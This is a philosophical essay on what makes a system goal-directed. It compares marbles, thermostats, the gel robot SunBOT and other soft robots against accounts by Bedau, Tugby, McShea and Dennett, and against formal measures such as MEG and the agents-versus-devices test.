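Requiring the restoring forces to be coordinated would exclude the magnet, but it would also exclude the regulation of blood, because the kidneys and the muscles each respond to the concentration of water and not to each other. We also cannot require the corrections to be independent of the disturbances, because the correction has to match the disturbance in any goal-directed system that works properly.

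Nagel later refined his requirement that corrections and disturbances be independent, allowing them to depend on each other only through the balance that the system itself brings about. A governor brings about such a balance when someone connects it to an engine. Bedau replies that a bowl does too. If we shatter the bowl, nothing returns the marble to its old place, just as nothing steadies the engine once the governor is disconnected.

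If we turn the bowl over and place the marble on top, the slightest push makes it roll further and further away. Similarly, the rubber strip that Yang and colleagues tested bent further and further when they changed the starting position of its foil screen. In both cases, rearranging the parts turns correction into its opposite. Corrections therefore depend on the arrangement of parts in both bowls and control systems.

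### Energy under the control of a signal

Tugby describes another way to exclude the marble, by requiring a negative feedback mechanism with something like a detector. He thinks marbles and pendulums clearly have no such mechanism. On a broad definition of negative feedback, though, the marble qualifies, because moving it away from the bottom produces a force that moves it back. The detector requirement must therefore be what excludes the marble, so we need to say what a detector adds.

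One answer looks at the energy that brings each system back.

| System | What brings it back | Where the energy comes from | What controls the supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marble | gravity | the push that moved it up the side | nothing |
| Pendulum | gravity | the push that set it swinging | nothing |
| Thermostat and boiler | heat from the boiler | fuel | a switch that responds to the room's temperature |
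| SunBOT under a lamp | shrinking of the lit side | the lamp | the shadow of the pillar's own tip |

The marble returns using energy that someone supplied by displacing it. But when cold air enters a house, the boiler has to burn fuel to warm the house again, and it starts because a switch responded to the temperature. A system passes this test if a signal that depends on the system's state controls energy that the disturbance did not supply.

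Unlike the 1943 definition of active behaviour, this test does not require the object to supply its own energy. A torpedo with a power cable would pass, because its microphones would still control how it used the power. The test also fits the last step of Powers's method, since a marble has no sensor for an experimenter to cover.

SunBOT passes, but less clearly than the thermostat, because the same light is both its signal and its fuel. In a thermostat the two are separate, since a small movement of a metal strip can switch on a large boiler. Only the pillar's bending towards the lamp qualifies. When the pillar straightens after the lamp goes out, nothing controls a supply of energy, and the pillar comes to rest like a marble rolling to the bottom of its bowl.

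Bedau's most elaborate pendulum has a steel bob that hangs from a rubber band above an electromagnet, which is powered by a generator at a distant waterfall. The number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge determines the temperature of the chamber, and so the length of the band. Bedau designed it to refute the suggestion that goal-directed systems are those in which disturbance and correction have only a complex and indirect connection. It also shows that a separate source of energy is not enough to make a system goal-directed. The bob's position has no effect on the power to the magnet. If a sensor raised the current whenever the bob strayed, the pendulum would be a simple positioning machine, and it would be much less obvious that it had no goal.

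Stars are more of a problem for the test. If the core of the Sun contracts slightly, it becomes hotter and fuses hydrogen faster. The extra heat makes the core expand and cool, and fusion slows again. The core's temperature controls the release of an enormous store of energy, and this keeps the temperature nearly steady. By the energy test, the Sun is as goal-directed as a thermostat.

Some readers will take this as a refutation. Others may accept it, as Tugby is willing to say that the water cycle and the rock cycle might well be goal-directed systems. They would not have to say that the marble has a goal too, because a system either has this kind of control or lacks it, and the marble lacks it, even though control can be more or less powerful in the systems that have it.

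### A small thing in a large field

Daniel McShea, a biologist at Duke University, looks for the difference in the system's surroundings instead of its parts. In an online essay, also called *Teleology*, he proposes that every goal-directed system consists of a smaller entity moving within a larger field that directs it. A homing torpedo, for example, moves within the sound that spreads from a ship. The sound directs the torpedo wherever it starts, which explains its plasticity, and redirects it wherever it strays, which explains its persistence. Because the field is present throughout, nothing in the future has to act on the present.

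The smaller entity must also move partly on its own. McShea illustrates this with a balloon full of helium. If he moves the balloon three centimetres to the left, each atom inside moves that far too on average, although at any moment it may be flying to the right after a collision. He calls the movement imposed by the larger thing "upper direction" and the rest "free". He does not think the atom has a goal, but he holds that every goal-directed system has a delicate balance between the two, because an entity that never strayed would have no errors to recover from.

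This may not exclude the marble. The marble lies within a gravitational field much larger than itself, and it returns whenever something moves it. It has little freedom, since it strays only when pushed, but SunBOT's pillar also has little, since it stands in one place and bends mostly as the light directs it. According to Aeon's *A new field theory reveals the hidden forces that guide us*, the theory explains even falling rocks. McShea and Babcock also reject the sharp division between systems that can intend or prefer things and systems that cannot. If the balance between direction and freedom is a matter of degree, then goal-directedness is too, and the marble would rank near the bottom.

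A thermostat fits McShea's account less well than SunBOT does. Its setting directs the temperature of the room, but the room contains the thermostat, which seems to reverse the containment the account requires. McShea could reply that containment need not be physical, as he allows when he writes about computers.

McShea's account has the advantage of giving a reason to say that SunBOT's goal concerns the light. Powers's test suggested that the pillar regulates the temperature of its own gel, but McShea would look at what surrounds and directs the pillar, which is the light from the lamp. He would have more difficulty with a torpedo in an empty sea. It has no field of sound around it, so it is hard to see what, on his account, could direct its search.

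In *Machine wanting* (2013), McShea argues that wants, preferences and cares are physical things or events, so no chain of pure logic can end in one. He concludes that a machine that did only logic would never want anything, and its behaviour would not be goal-directed. In his online essay, he imagines a bear charging at a purely logical being in the woods. The being works out that the bear will knock it down and eat it, but does nothing, because none of these facts makes it care.

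McShea suggests that a want moves people to run, and that a want is probably a field of some kind in the brain that contains and directs whatever produces thought and behaviour. *Machine wanting* allows that an ordinary computer could simulate this containment virtually. But McShea sees reasons to think that goal direction works better when the containment is physical, in which case machines that want things may need a new kind of hardware.

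SunBOT is about as unlike a logic machine as a robot can be, and the light that directs it is a physical field, but this does not show that it wants the light. McShea identifies wants with fields inside the creature that has them, and the light is outside SunBOT. He treats wants as one kind of directing field among many, so SunBOT could have a goal without wanting anything.

### Represented goals and unused powers

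People who disagree about the marble may be using "goal" in two different senses. An explicit goal is one the system represents, as a traveller has a destination in mind. An implicit goal is an outcome that the system's behaviour reliably converges on, whether or not the system represents it.

A person's explicit goal can differ from the result their behaviour converges on. A driver who wants to reach a hospital but has typed the wrong address into the navigation system will recover from every wrong turn and arrive at the wrong place. The driver's explicit goal is to reach the hospital, but the car's movements converge on somewhere else. An explicit goal can even be impossible, so that no behaviour could converge on it. Tugby uses an example from the philosopher Douglas Ehring, in which Smith tries to accelerate a spaceship past the speed of light.

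Okasha thinks that an inner representation of the end state is the most promising candidate for what goal-directed processes have in common, though he is not sure that it covers every case. The representation does not have to be conscious, since a system could compare a stored state with its actual state and then change the actual one to match. Marbles and pendulums store no such state. A thermostat is a more plausible case, and Frederick Adams, whose view Tugby discusses, held that its dial position represents the target temperature. Tugby suspects that this is only a metaphor, because a thermostat has nothing resembling a mind.

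SunBOT stores neither the direction of the lamp nor a temperature, so any goal it has is implicit. Showing that SunBOT represents nothing therefore rules out only an explicit goal. The equilibrium problem remains, since the marble's movement converges too.

Convergence is also a poor definition for systems that never reach their goals. *The property of goal-directedness* (Tugby, 2024) considers the obvious remedy of asking what the system would do in other circumstances. Suppose a cat crouches at a mousehole and no mouse comes out. Perhaps catching a mouse counts as its goal because it would have caught one that appeared.

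Tugby shows that this has the same problem as attempts to define dispositions, such as fragility, by what would happen to a thing. An electric wire can be live even though a device would cut off its power the moment anything touched it, so that no current would flow. In the same way, the cat may be waiting for a mouse even though its owner would distract it with salmon the moment a mouse appeared. Adding "unless something interferes" does not help if interference means whatever stops the cat from catching the mouse, because the definition then means only that the cat would catch the mouse unless it did not.

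Tugby therefore explores the idea that goal-directedness is a disposition, or power. It would be a real property of a complex system, directed at an outcome whether or not that outcome ever occurs. What the system would do in various circumstances would be evidence of the power, not the power itself. On this view, a SunBOT in a dark cupboard could still be directed at facing a light, even if someone had arranged to freeze its water as soon as a lamp came on.

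Tugby thinks that all powers are directed at some end, even those of an electron, and that goal-directed powers differ in being plastic and persistent. Powers come in degrees (some glasses are more fragile than others), so goal-directedness can too. He leaves open how much plasticity and persistence a system needs, but is inclined to set the threshold low. His account explains how a system can have a goal it never reaches, but not why the marble has no goal, if it has none.

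An object doesn't have a better claim to a goal just because it keeps its tendency when moved. A roly-poly toy, which has a weight in its rounded base, rights itself on any table, yet it has no better claim to a goal than the marble. So SunBOT can't be distinguished from the marble as a goal seeker just because it seems to keep its power when someone moves it to another tank, while the marble seems to lose its tendency to return when someone lifts it out of the bowl.

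### What the pendulums show

Bedau concludes that a system's causal workings do not determine whether it has a goal. The conditions he examines require more variables or more complicated connections between them. He thinks having a goal is different in kind from lacking one, so added complexity could not give a system a goal. On his view, the marble is not even slightly goal-directed, because its behaviour has no value for anyone or anything.

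Bedau's argument works well against the idea that complexity gives a system a goal. Traffic on the Golden Gate Bridge makes a pendulum more complicated but no better at correcting itself, so we shouldn't expect the pendulum to gain a goal. But a defender can require a particular structure rather than complexity, such as energy controlled by a signal. Even a toilet tank has this structure, since its float controls the flow from a pressurised pipe, though none of Bedau's pendulums does. He does say in a note that accounts based on feedback loops face analogous objections, and the Sun is the sort of example that would support him.

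Tugby doubts that such examples can settle much, because they rely on intuitions about what falls under a concept. A defender could argue that we should revise our intuitions, as people did when they stopped calling whales fish. But the defender would then need a good reason to group thermostats, torpedoes and SunBOT together. Zoologists had a good reason to group whales with other mammals, since whales share a great deal with them.

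Okasha doubts that there is such a reason. Philosophers describe both a tadpole's growth into a frog and a salmon's return to the stream where it hatched as goal-directed. He points out that understanding how one of these works doesn't help us understand how the other works, and they may be alike only on the surface.

His point is fair for that list, but it has less force against the narrower class of systems in which a signal controls a supply of energy. For example, Wiener's knowledge of overshooting machines helped to explain purpose tremor, an unsteadiness of the hand. Swings of that kind cannot build up in a marble in a still bowl, so the marble does differ from machines that use a supply of energy to correct themselves. SunBOT belongs with those machines while its lamp is shining, although the Sun belongs with them too.

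## A goal as part of the best description of behaviour

People who try to distinguish SunBOT from a marble usually look for something in or around the machine, such as a detector, a controlled supply of energy or a directing field. The philosopher Daniel Dennett started instead from the person trying to predict what a system will do. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), he examined systems whose behaviour we can at least sometimes explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to them. Applied to SunBOT, this suggests that the pillar has a goal if treating it as having one is a good way to predict what it will do. We then have to ask how good this method is and which other methods to compare it with.

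### Three ways to predict a gel pillar

Dennett distinguishes three strategies for predicting behaviour, which he calls stances. From the physical stance, we predict what a system will do from its actual state and the laws of nature. Qian and colleagues took this stance when they modelled the flow of heat and water in the gel.

Lancaster University's *Instrumentalism 2* quotes Dennett as saying that, from the design stance, we rely on what we know or assume about a system's design, often without examining its insides. Someone who has read that SunBOT is a light tracker can predict that it will turn when the lamp moves, without knowing that it contains gold.

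The intentional stance treats a system as a rational agent that acts on its beliefs to satisfy its desires. SunBOT "wants" to face the light and "believes" the light is on its left, so it will bend left.

According to *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991), the physical stance gives the most reliable predictions and the intentional stance the least reliable, but more reliable predictions take more effort. If you throw a brick at someone, you can easily predict from the intentional stance that they will duck. Nobody could predict it by tracing light from the brick to the eye and signals from the eye to the muscles.

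Dennett is willing to take the intentional stance towards very simple things. In *Philosophy Now*, he gives the example of a thermostat, which "wants" to maintain a certain temperature and regularly updates its "belief" about the current temperature. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett spells out such an explanation, in which the thermostat closed its switch at noon because it perceived that the room was below 65 degrees, wanted it to be at 65, and thought that closing the switch would warm it.

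We can predict the switch correctly from these beliefs and desires, but also from the rule that it closes below 65 degrees. Bennett contrasts the thermostat with an animal that seeks food in many different ways, each set off by different sensory inputs. He doubts that a physiologist would find anything that these movements share and the animal's other movements lack. If he is right, describing the movements as attempts to get food captures a pattern that a description of the mechanism would miss. By this standard, the case for saying that SunBOT has a goal is weak, because a single mechanism of heat, shrinking and shade already explains all its bending.

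Mechanically different things can share one short description without having a goal. Clocks work by springs, quartz crystals or falling weights, and "it tells the time" covers them all, but a clock has only a function. So it isn't enough for a defender of SunBOT's goal to point out that one short description predicts both the gel pillar and a motorised solar panel with electronic sensors, which turn to face the light by almost entirely different mechanisms.

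### Patterns that nobody has to notice

If a goal is part of a useful way to predict a machine, it might seem to exist only in the predictor's mind. Dennett wrote *Real Patterns* partly to answer the same worry about beliefs and desires. He begins with a much simpler case, a picture of 900 black or white dots.

We can send someone the picture by listing every dot, which takes 900 bits. But if it consists of ten rows, each with ten black dots, then ten white, then ten black, and so on, apart from a few stray dots, we can send that rule and a list of the exceptions, which takes far fewer bits. As the number of stray dots grows, the list gets longer, until using the rule no longer saves any bits. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is more efficient than the full list, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

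His more ambitious example is the Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway and played out on a grid of cells that are either on or off. At each step, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three turns on or stays on, and every other cell turns off or stays off. This rule predicts everything that happens on the grid. Yet some groups of five cells, called gliders, travel diagonally across it. A builder could in principle combine enough of these and other groups to make a computer that plays chess.

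Such a computer would cover trillions of cells. To predict its next move from the rule, an observer would have to update all of them through a few hundred thousand steps. An observer who knew that the computer was playing chess could look for a good move instead. This prediction could be wrong, since the program might play badly or be damaged by stray cells, but it would take far less work. So a goal can still help with prediction even when the mechanism is completely known.

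The saving is much smaller for SunBOT. Suppose a lamp can stand in any of 36 compass directions around the pillar, ten degrees apart, and the pillar can lean in any of the same 36. A table of the lean for each lamp position needs log₂ 36, or about 5.17, bits per entry, or about 186 bits in total. In any language with words for pointing and light, "It points at the light" gives the same table in far fewer bits. If the 36 leans were random, we would probably need the whole table.

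SunBOT's behaviour therefore contains a real pattern, but we can describe it without mentioning a goal. "It bends towards its heated side" is as short as "It points at the light" and also gives all 36 directions. The description about light needs exceptions for the effects of a warm wire and a dim lamp, while the description about heat predicts the first effect and helps to explain the second. But the description about heat must include the tip's shadow to predict how far the pillar bends. It is hard to say which description is shorter overall.

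The case for saying OsciBot has a goal is stronger on this approach than on the feedback account, because its loop doesn't maintain a particular distance from the lamp. The short description "it flees the light" predicts that the robot will move away from a lamp and stop when someone switches the lamp off. By Dennett's standard that pattern is real too, although the mechanical description, "light makes its strip beat, and the beating drives it away from the lamp", is not much longer.

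### Agent or device?

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this comparison into a calculation. An observer watches a system that receives inputs and produces outputs. A device description gives a rule that leads from inputs to outputs. An agent description gives a goal and assumes that the system mostly does what serves the goal best. The observer starts with even odds between the two kinds and then applies Bayes' rule, which favours whichever kind made the observed behaviour more probable:

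probability that it is an agent = A / (A + D).

Here A is the probability that the agent descriptions, averaged together, gave to the behaviour, and D is the same for the device descriptions.

In one version, a description that takes n bits to write starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ. If a goal and a mechanical rule both predict the behaviour perfectly, but the rule takes three more bits to write, the goal has eight times the rule's weight. SunBOT's two descriptions are about equally long, so a slight change of wording could change which has more weight.

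Orseau and colleagues say much the same about the thermostat, which they place on a "knife edge" because the rule "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating" is about as simple as the goal "keep the temperature close to the setting". A goal describes a falling stone less well. If we say that the stone wants to reach the ground, we still have to explain why it follows a parabola, which Newton's laws predict directly. Similarly, saying that a marble rocking back and forth in a bowl wants to reach the bottom would not explain why it keeps rolling past.

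The team tested the method in a small simulated maze with four coloured balloons, where a triangle moved one square at a time. Under the device description, the triangle's next move depended only on its last move and on what was in front of it, which allows 24 situations. Under the agent description, the triangle headed for one of the balloons, usually by the best route. The table shows how well each kind of description fitted six paths. Each figure is minus the natural logarithm of the path's probability under that description, so a lower figure is a better fit.

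| Path of the triangle | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| runs in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| reaches a balloon by a slow route | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| follows the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| heads for one balloon, then for another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| moves at random | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The straight path favours an agent by about 940 to one. On the slow route, the triangle took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough, but it was still classified as an agent because it was unlikely to reach that balloon by accident.

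These results depend on which goals the observer considers. Orseau and colleagues argue that the triangle following the walls no longer seems to want to avoid hitting them once we describe it with a rule such as "when there is a wall in front, turn right". That seems right, but their calculation did not test it, because reaching a balloon was the only kind of goal they included. The choice of goals did change the result for the path towards two balloons, which counted as an agent's path only when the team allowed agents to change goals. Without that option, the agent figure rose to 92.1 and the device description did better.

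Another problem is that a device description can be any computer program, including one that works out the best move for any goal it receives. We can therefore redescribe every agent as a device by adding that planning program, which lengthens the description by the same amount however long we watch. Orseau and colleagues consider penalising devices for the time they take to compute. But agents would face no such penalty for their planning, so everything may start to look like an agent. To compensate, the team suggests penalising complicated goals more heavily.

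The chess computer in the Game of Life shows why a description should be judged partly by how long it takes to use. For anyone with limited time, a description that requires thinking about chess is better than one that requires updating trillions of cells, even if the two are equally short. This consideration does not support attributing a goal to SunBOT, because neither of the pillar's short descriptions takes any planning to use.

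### Scoring a goal against chance

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes another measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). MEG scores how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random. Researchers devised these measures with AI in mind, but the mathematics applies equally to a mouse or a pillar of gel.

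The method begins with a causal model, a diagram of what affects what. In the team's example, a piece of cheese lies to the left or right of a mouse. The cheese's position affects which way the mouse goes, and the position and direction together determine whether the mouse gets the cheese. The modeller supposes that the mouse chooses its direction and that each outcome has a value for it, such as +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.

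The next step is to work out what a mouse with that goal would do. MacDermott and colleagues don't assume that it would always succeed, since a clumsy mouse can want cheese too. For each level of success, they take the most random behaviour that achieves it, which avoids building in anything about the mouse except its goal and its skill. For a single choice, this makes the probability of each option proportional to

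e<sup>β × value of the option</sup>,

where β represents skill. When β is zero, the mouse chooses at random. As β grows, it chooses the better option more and more reliably. A negative β describes a mouse that tends to choose the worse one.

MEG uses the β that predicts the actual behaviour best. For a single choice among n options, the score is the average of

ln(probability the model gave to the option chosen) − ln(1/n),

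where the average is over what the system actually does. For a series of choices, we add up the terms. The unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits.

Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best β gives that option a probability of 0.8, which makes it four times as likely as the other. The values differ by 2, so e<sup>2β</sup> = 4 and β = ln 2, or about 0.69. The score is then

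0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 ≈ −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.

The same calculation gives the other rows of this table.

| How often it chooses the better option | MEG score (nats) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.69 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 20% | 0.19 |
| 0% | 0.69 |

MacDermott and colleagues point out that a mouse that always runs from the cheese scores as high as one that always runs to it. They regard the score as a measure of how unlikely the mouse's results are to be an accident, and always missing the cheese is as hard to do by accident as always finding it. They add that one could give a negative sign to any behaviour that does worse than chance. Without the sign, OsciBot, which always moves away from a lamp, gets the same score for the goal of approaching it as Hou and colleagues' gel, which follows the light.

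The highest possible score also rises with the number of options. With 36 directions to lean in, a pillar that always faces the lamp can score ln 36, or about 3.58 nats, for each lamp position. If we divide the circle into 360 directions, the same pillar can score 5.89. Scores are comparable only when their models divide the possibilities in similar ways, so it makes little sense to say that SunBOT is five times as goal-directed as the mouse.

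One of the team's experiments is relevant to the objection that behaviour fits too many goals. In a simulated grid of forty squares, they calculated the best way to reach a target region and then scored it. The score was 37.8 when the target was one square and 18.9 when it was four, because more kinds of behaviour succeed by chance with a larger target. But when the team searched for the best-fitting goal, the score stayed above 32, because the best route always led to the nearest squares. Similarly, facing the lamp should fit SunBOT better than leaning somewhere over the left half of the tank, even when the pillar does both.

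Under MEG, a system that affects a later outcome only through an earlier one scores at least as high for the earlier outcome as for the later one. SunBOT's bending affects how much light it collects only by changing how squarely it faces the lamp. It must therefore score at least as high for facing the lamp as for collecting light, even though its makers wanted it to collect light.

MEG cannot exclude the marble. Suppose someone releases the marble to the left or right of a bowl's lowest point and we count the direction it rolls as its choice. It always rolls towards the bottom, so it scores 0.69 for the goal of reaching the bottom, as high as the perfect mouse. MEG compares predictions based on the goal with random guesses, which are easy to beat for almost any regular behaviour. Orseau and colleagues' method is better here because it also compares the goal with a mechanical rule.

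This method also can't show which of two outcomes a system pursues if they always occur together, as SunBOT's pointing and its temperature do while the experimenters only move the lamp. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions might separate true goals from those that merely fit the observed cases, and the related paper *Discovering Agents* takes this approach. The disturbances in Powers's test are interventions of this kind.

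*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) uses a different comparison, measuring how much more likely a system's behaviour would be if it came from pursuing a randomly chosen goal in nearly the best way than if the behaviour itself were chosen at random. In the paper's small simulated worlds, higher-scoring behaviour tended to keep more future states within reach and to stay in place less often. Those signs may suit a far-sighted planner, but they are strange ones to look for in SunBOT, since the pillar succeeds by coming to rest.

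### Whether a score can be a fact about the pillar

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that no measure of goal-directedness is objective. In their view, a score measures only how well a formal model fits the system, and someone with a different model may get a different score. They support this by changing the story of the mouse.

Rajcic and Søgaard first remove the cheese. Every mouse then scores zero for getting it, however it moves. Since zero is also the highest possible score, wandering at random is indistinguishable from the best possible pursuit. They conclude that the definition is too permissive, because it lets anything count as directed towards whatever that thing cannot affect.

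This seems too harsh. A student who gets no marks on an exam with no questions has shown no knowledge, even though nobody could have done better. MacDermott and colleagues say that their score measures the evidence for a goal, and that a system may have a goal without such evidence. Likewise, the way SunBOT stands in a dark tank gives no evidence about whether it has the goal of facing a light.

Next, Rajcic and Søgaard replace the mouse with a stone that cannot move. The stone has only one option, so the formula gives ln 1 − ln 1, which is zero. They accept that the 2024 paper may already deal with this case, because it proves that a system scores zero for any outcome it has no influence over.

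In their third case, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. They say the score depends on whether we count the mouse as affecting the outcome. The proof covers only models with no causal path from the mouse's choice to the outcome, and someone could draw such a path here. But its reasoning still applies. If both directions have the same value, the goal gives no reason to prefer either, so the model predicts random movement and the score is again zero. The score could rise only if the modeller assigned value to something else, such as arriving quickly, and that would be a different goal.

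The marble supports their conclusion better than the black hole does. It scored 0.69 when we treated the direction it rolls as the choice. If we instead treat its starting side as the choice, it scores zero, like the mouse near the black hole, because it ends at the bottom from either side. Both models accurately describe the same marble and bowl, and the formula gives us no way to decide which of the marble's movements, if any, to count as a choice.

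Rajcic and Søgaard raise the problem of granularity, or how finely to specify a goal. Does the mouse want this piece of cheese or any piece? Would it still go for the cheese if it could eat it only later, or if someone separated out the protein? We can always add another condition to the description of a goal, and they see no general way to decide which conditions belong.

We could answer many of these questions by experiment, for example by swapping the cheese or delaying the meal and seeing what the mouse does. For SunBOT, the mirror test would distinguish facing the lamp from facing its light. Some conditions can never make a difference. The gel works only in water, so no trial could distinguish "face the light" from "face the light while under water", and we lose nothing by leaving the choice open. The problem is much worse for mice and people, because the goals we might attribute to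 them could differ in situations that nobody will ever set up.

Rajcic and Søgaard describe a method, published by Tom Everitt and colleagues in 2025, that might help with the stone. It first estimates what a system is able to do, then measures how much of that ability the system uses for a task. This should distinguish a system that is unable to reach a goal from one that is not pursuing it. But the distinction has little use for a gel pillar, which bends whenever the light is strong enough and is unable to bend when the light is too dim.

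Rajcic and Søgaard also argue from Dennett's own view. Dennett accepts that several intentional descriptions of one system can be equally good if they all predict its behaviour well. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measurement based on his view cannot then reveal a goal that belongs to the system alone. They recommend studying how goal-directed behaviour arises in simulations, where an observer can look for features such as persistence without assuming that the system has a goal inside it. But to identify persistence, the observer has to know which outcome the system persists towards, so the problem of how to describe that outcome returns.

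Their argument shows that the score depends on which variables we choose, but it does not follow that the goal is unreal. Someone walking along a moving train may be going at 5 kilometres an hour relative to the carriage and 105 relative to the ground. Both speeds are matters of fact, although we have to say which we mean. Similarly, once we have chosen what counts as an option and what counts as an outcome, the system's behaviour determines its MEG score.

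But the comparison with speed is imperfect, because a simple sum converts a speed relative to the train into a speed relative to the ground, whereas no similar rule converts a marble's 0.69 into its zero. Dennett rejects the philosopher Donald Davidson's similar comparison between rival interpretations of a person and the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales. Unlike the two scales, which never disagree about the weather, two interpretations can disagree about what a person will do next, and each may be right about equally often over her lifetime. Dennett thinks there might then be no deeper fact about which interpretation gives her real beliefs.

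In *True Believers*, Dennett compares two views of belief. On one, whether a person has a belief is like whether she has a virus, an objective fact about what is inside her. On the other, it is more like whether she has talent. He takes the philosopher Richard Rorty to hold that this second view makes beliefs a matter of taste, and he disagrees. Astrologers also see patterns in human affairs, but Dennett observes that nobody has grown rich by betting on those patterns, only by selling them. If SunBOT's goal is part of a pattern in its behaviour, it is more like a talent, which we recognise by what someone reliably does and not by finding an extra thing inside.

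The gel pillar is in one respect a better case for objectivity than a person, because its rival descriptions do not predict equally well. Suppose Jones predicts its behaviour by saying that it faces the light, and Brown by heat and shade. Both will do far better than chance while the experimenters only move the lamp. If the experimenters use a warm wire or a dim lamp, Brown should be right and Jones wrong. Jones can keep the simpler description and accept a few errors, as engineers do when they use Newton's physics instead of Einstein's. Jones's description still captures a real pattern, but Brown can predict everything in that pattern without mentioning a goal.

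## Whether explanation by design leaves a goal anything to explain

Engineers can explain why SunBOT bends without mentioning a goal. They can also explain why the pillar has the structure it has, since they made it. Someone who doubts that simple robots have goals can combine these two explanations into an argument:

1. Everything the robot does follows from its make-up and its surroundings.
2. Its make-up is as it is because of its designer.
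3. If we can fully explain what a thing does without mentioning a goal of its own, we have no reason to credit it with one.
4. So the robot has no goal.

The premises show only that we have no reason to think the robot has a goal. To conclude that it has none, the sceptic also needs a rule against believing in things that explain nothing. Most people accept that rule for ghosts, so the sceptic can fairly use it here.

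Premise 2 answers a question that premise 1 leaves open, though premises 1 and 3 may seem to be enough without it. Heat, water and shade explain why the pillar bends when light strikes it, but not how a piece of gel came to be so well suited to facing lamps. Someone might think that only a goal could explain that. The sceptic replies that the goal behind the pillar's structure belonged to its designers, who wanted something that would face a light.

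### Intention, plan and make-up

"Design" can mean the maker's intention, the plan the maker follows or the physical make-up of the finished thing. SunBOT's makers intended to produce a surface that keeps facing the sun. Their plan was a recipe for a gel pillar containing gold particles. Its physical make-up is the gel that came out of the mould, including any pores and flaws.

A pillar's make-up, the plan for it and its makers' intention can differ. If there is a casting fault, the make-up departs from the plan, and if the recipe is poor, the plan does not achieve what the makers intended. A pillar made exactly to plan can also do things its makers neither planned nor intended.

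The review *Embodying Physical Computing into Soft Robots* (2025) describes the rhythms of some soft robots as "hard-wired into physical design", which makes them difficult to reprogram. "Design" here means the robot's make-up. In that sense a robot does everything by design, including going wrong, but it does not follow that anyone intended everything it does. The sceptic's argument makes it easy to confuse make-up with intention, because premise 1 is about make-up, while premise 2 is convincing mainly if we take "design" to mean intention.

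### Behaviour that nobody planned

Zhao first noticed the swinging that drives OsciBot in a gel pillar, and his team at UCLA later explained it. They treated the pillar as a springy beam under water, and their formula predicted how often it would swing with more than 90% agreement. If we ignore the drag of the water, a pillar twice as long should swing a quarter as often. So premise 1 is true of the swinging, but nobody had given the pillar its structure in order to make it swing.

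The same paper describes the pillar's hinge, the place where it bends, as "not preprogrammed or predesigned". The team left a hinge out of the plan because they intended one to form wherever the light fell, so despite that description, the hinge is not another case of unplanned behaviour.

A hopping robot from AMOLF, a research institute in Amsterdam, is harder to classify. It is described in *Physical synchronization of soft self-oscillating limbs for fast and autonomous locomotion* (Comoretto, Schomaker and Overvelde, 2024). Each of its two legs is an inflatable pouch with its own small air pump. A steady flow of air makes a kink repeatedly form in the pouch, travel along it and disappear, so the leg steps without a timing signal. When the robot is upside down, its legs step at different rates. On the ground they fall into step, because the movement of one leg helps to set off the other,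 and the robot hops about twice a second. When it runs into an obstacle, the contact puts its legs out of step and the robot turns on the spot. It got out of a U-shaped enclosure after a series of these random turns.

AMOLF's *This soft robot “thinks” with its legs* presents the synchrony of such legs as unexpected and the turning at obstacles as even more surprising. This is weak evidence about what the team foresaw, since institutes like to present their results as surprising. The group had hoped for something similar about three years before it published the robot. In AMOLF's *Responsive soft robots inspired by sputtering ketchup bottle*, from 2022, the doctoral student Luuk van Laake says that one ultimately wants a robot that changes its gait when it meets an obstacle. However, the later paper describes no part added to make the robot turn.

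Van Laake's own work is a clearer example of surprise. In his computer model of two air valves connected to one reservoir, the valves began to open alternately, which he calls "entirely unexpected". Real valves did the same, and the group used the effect to make a four-legged robot walk.

Comoretto and colleagues did plan for their hopping robot to follow a light. Its turns at obstacles have random results, so they thought it needed extra sensing to give it a direction. They added two light sensors that each switch on the opposite leg, much as each spot on Holt's imaginary swimmer is connected to the opposite fin. The robot turns when one sensor detects light and hops forward when both do, and it followed a person carrying a lamp.

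*Embodying autonomy in soft machines via mechano-fluidic nonlinearities* (Comoretto, 2025) also describes another machine that changes direction at a wall, using parts Comoretto chose for the purpose. Contact with the wall kinks a tube, and an elastic shell with two stable shapes gives the machine a short-term memory of the contact. Both machines turn at walls, but only this one has parts for doing so. If having the goal of avoiding walls depended on whether someone had planned the turning, we could not tell which machine had the goal by watching them.

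The last example is a ribbon that gets out of mazes. Zhao, Chi and colleagues (2022) made the first version from a liquid crystal elastomer and described it in *Twisting for soft intelligent autonomous robot in unstructured environments*. (Yao Zhao led this work at North Carolina State University; Yusen Zhao worked on OsciBot.) Lerner (2022) explains in *Soft ‘Rotini’ Robots Navigate with a Snap* that the twisted ribbon rolls across any surface hotter than about 55 °C because the part touching the surface contracts and the part in the air does not. When it meets an obstacle, its middle flexes and snaps, sending it in another direction. Shu Yang, a materials scientist who joined the project, recalls that her colleagues had found the rolling and were wondering about the science behind it before she noticed the snapping.

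This ribbon could escape simple enclosures but not a gap between two parallel walls. Zhao, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Physically intelligent autonomous soft robotic maze escaper*, set the walls ten centimetres apart on a plate at 120 °C. At first the heat untwisted the ribbon, making it veer slightly as it rolled. After 12 snaps its temperature had settled, and it then rolled straight back and forth over the same spot. The team's new ribbon is coiled along one half and only twisted along the other. Its ends have different diameters, so it rolls in a curve, as a paper cup does. It escaped the same gap after 12 snaps, in less than 1,000 seconds. Jie Yin, who led the group, says in Nautilus' *The Wisdom of a Brainless Robot* (2023) that they wanted a robot that could solve a maze by itself.

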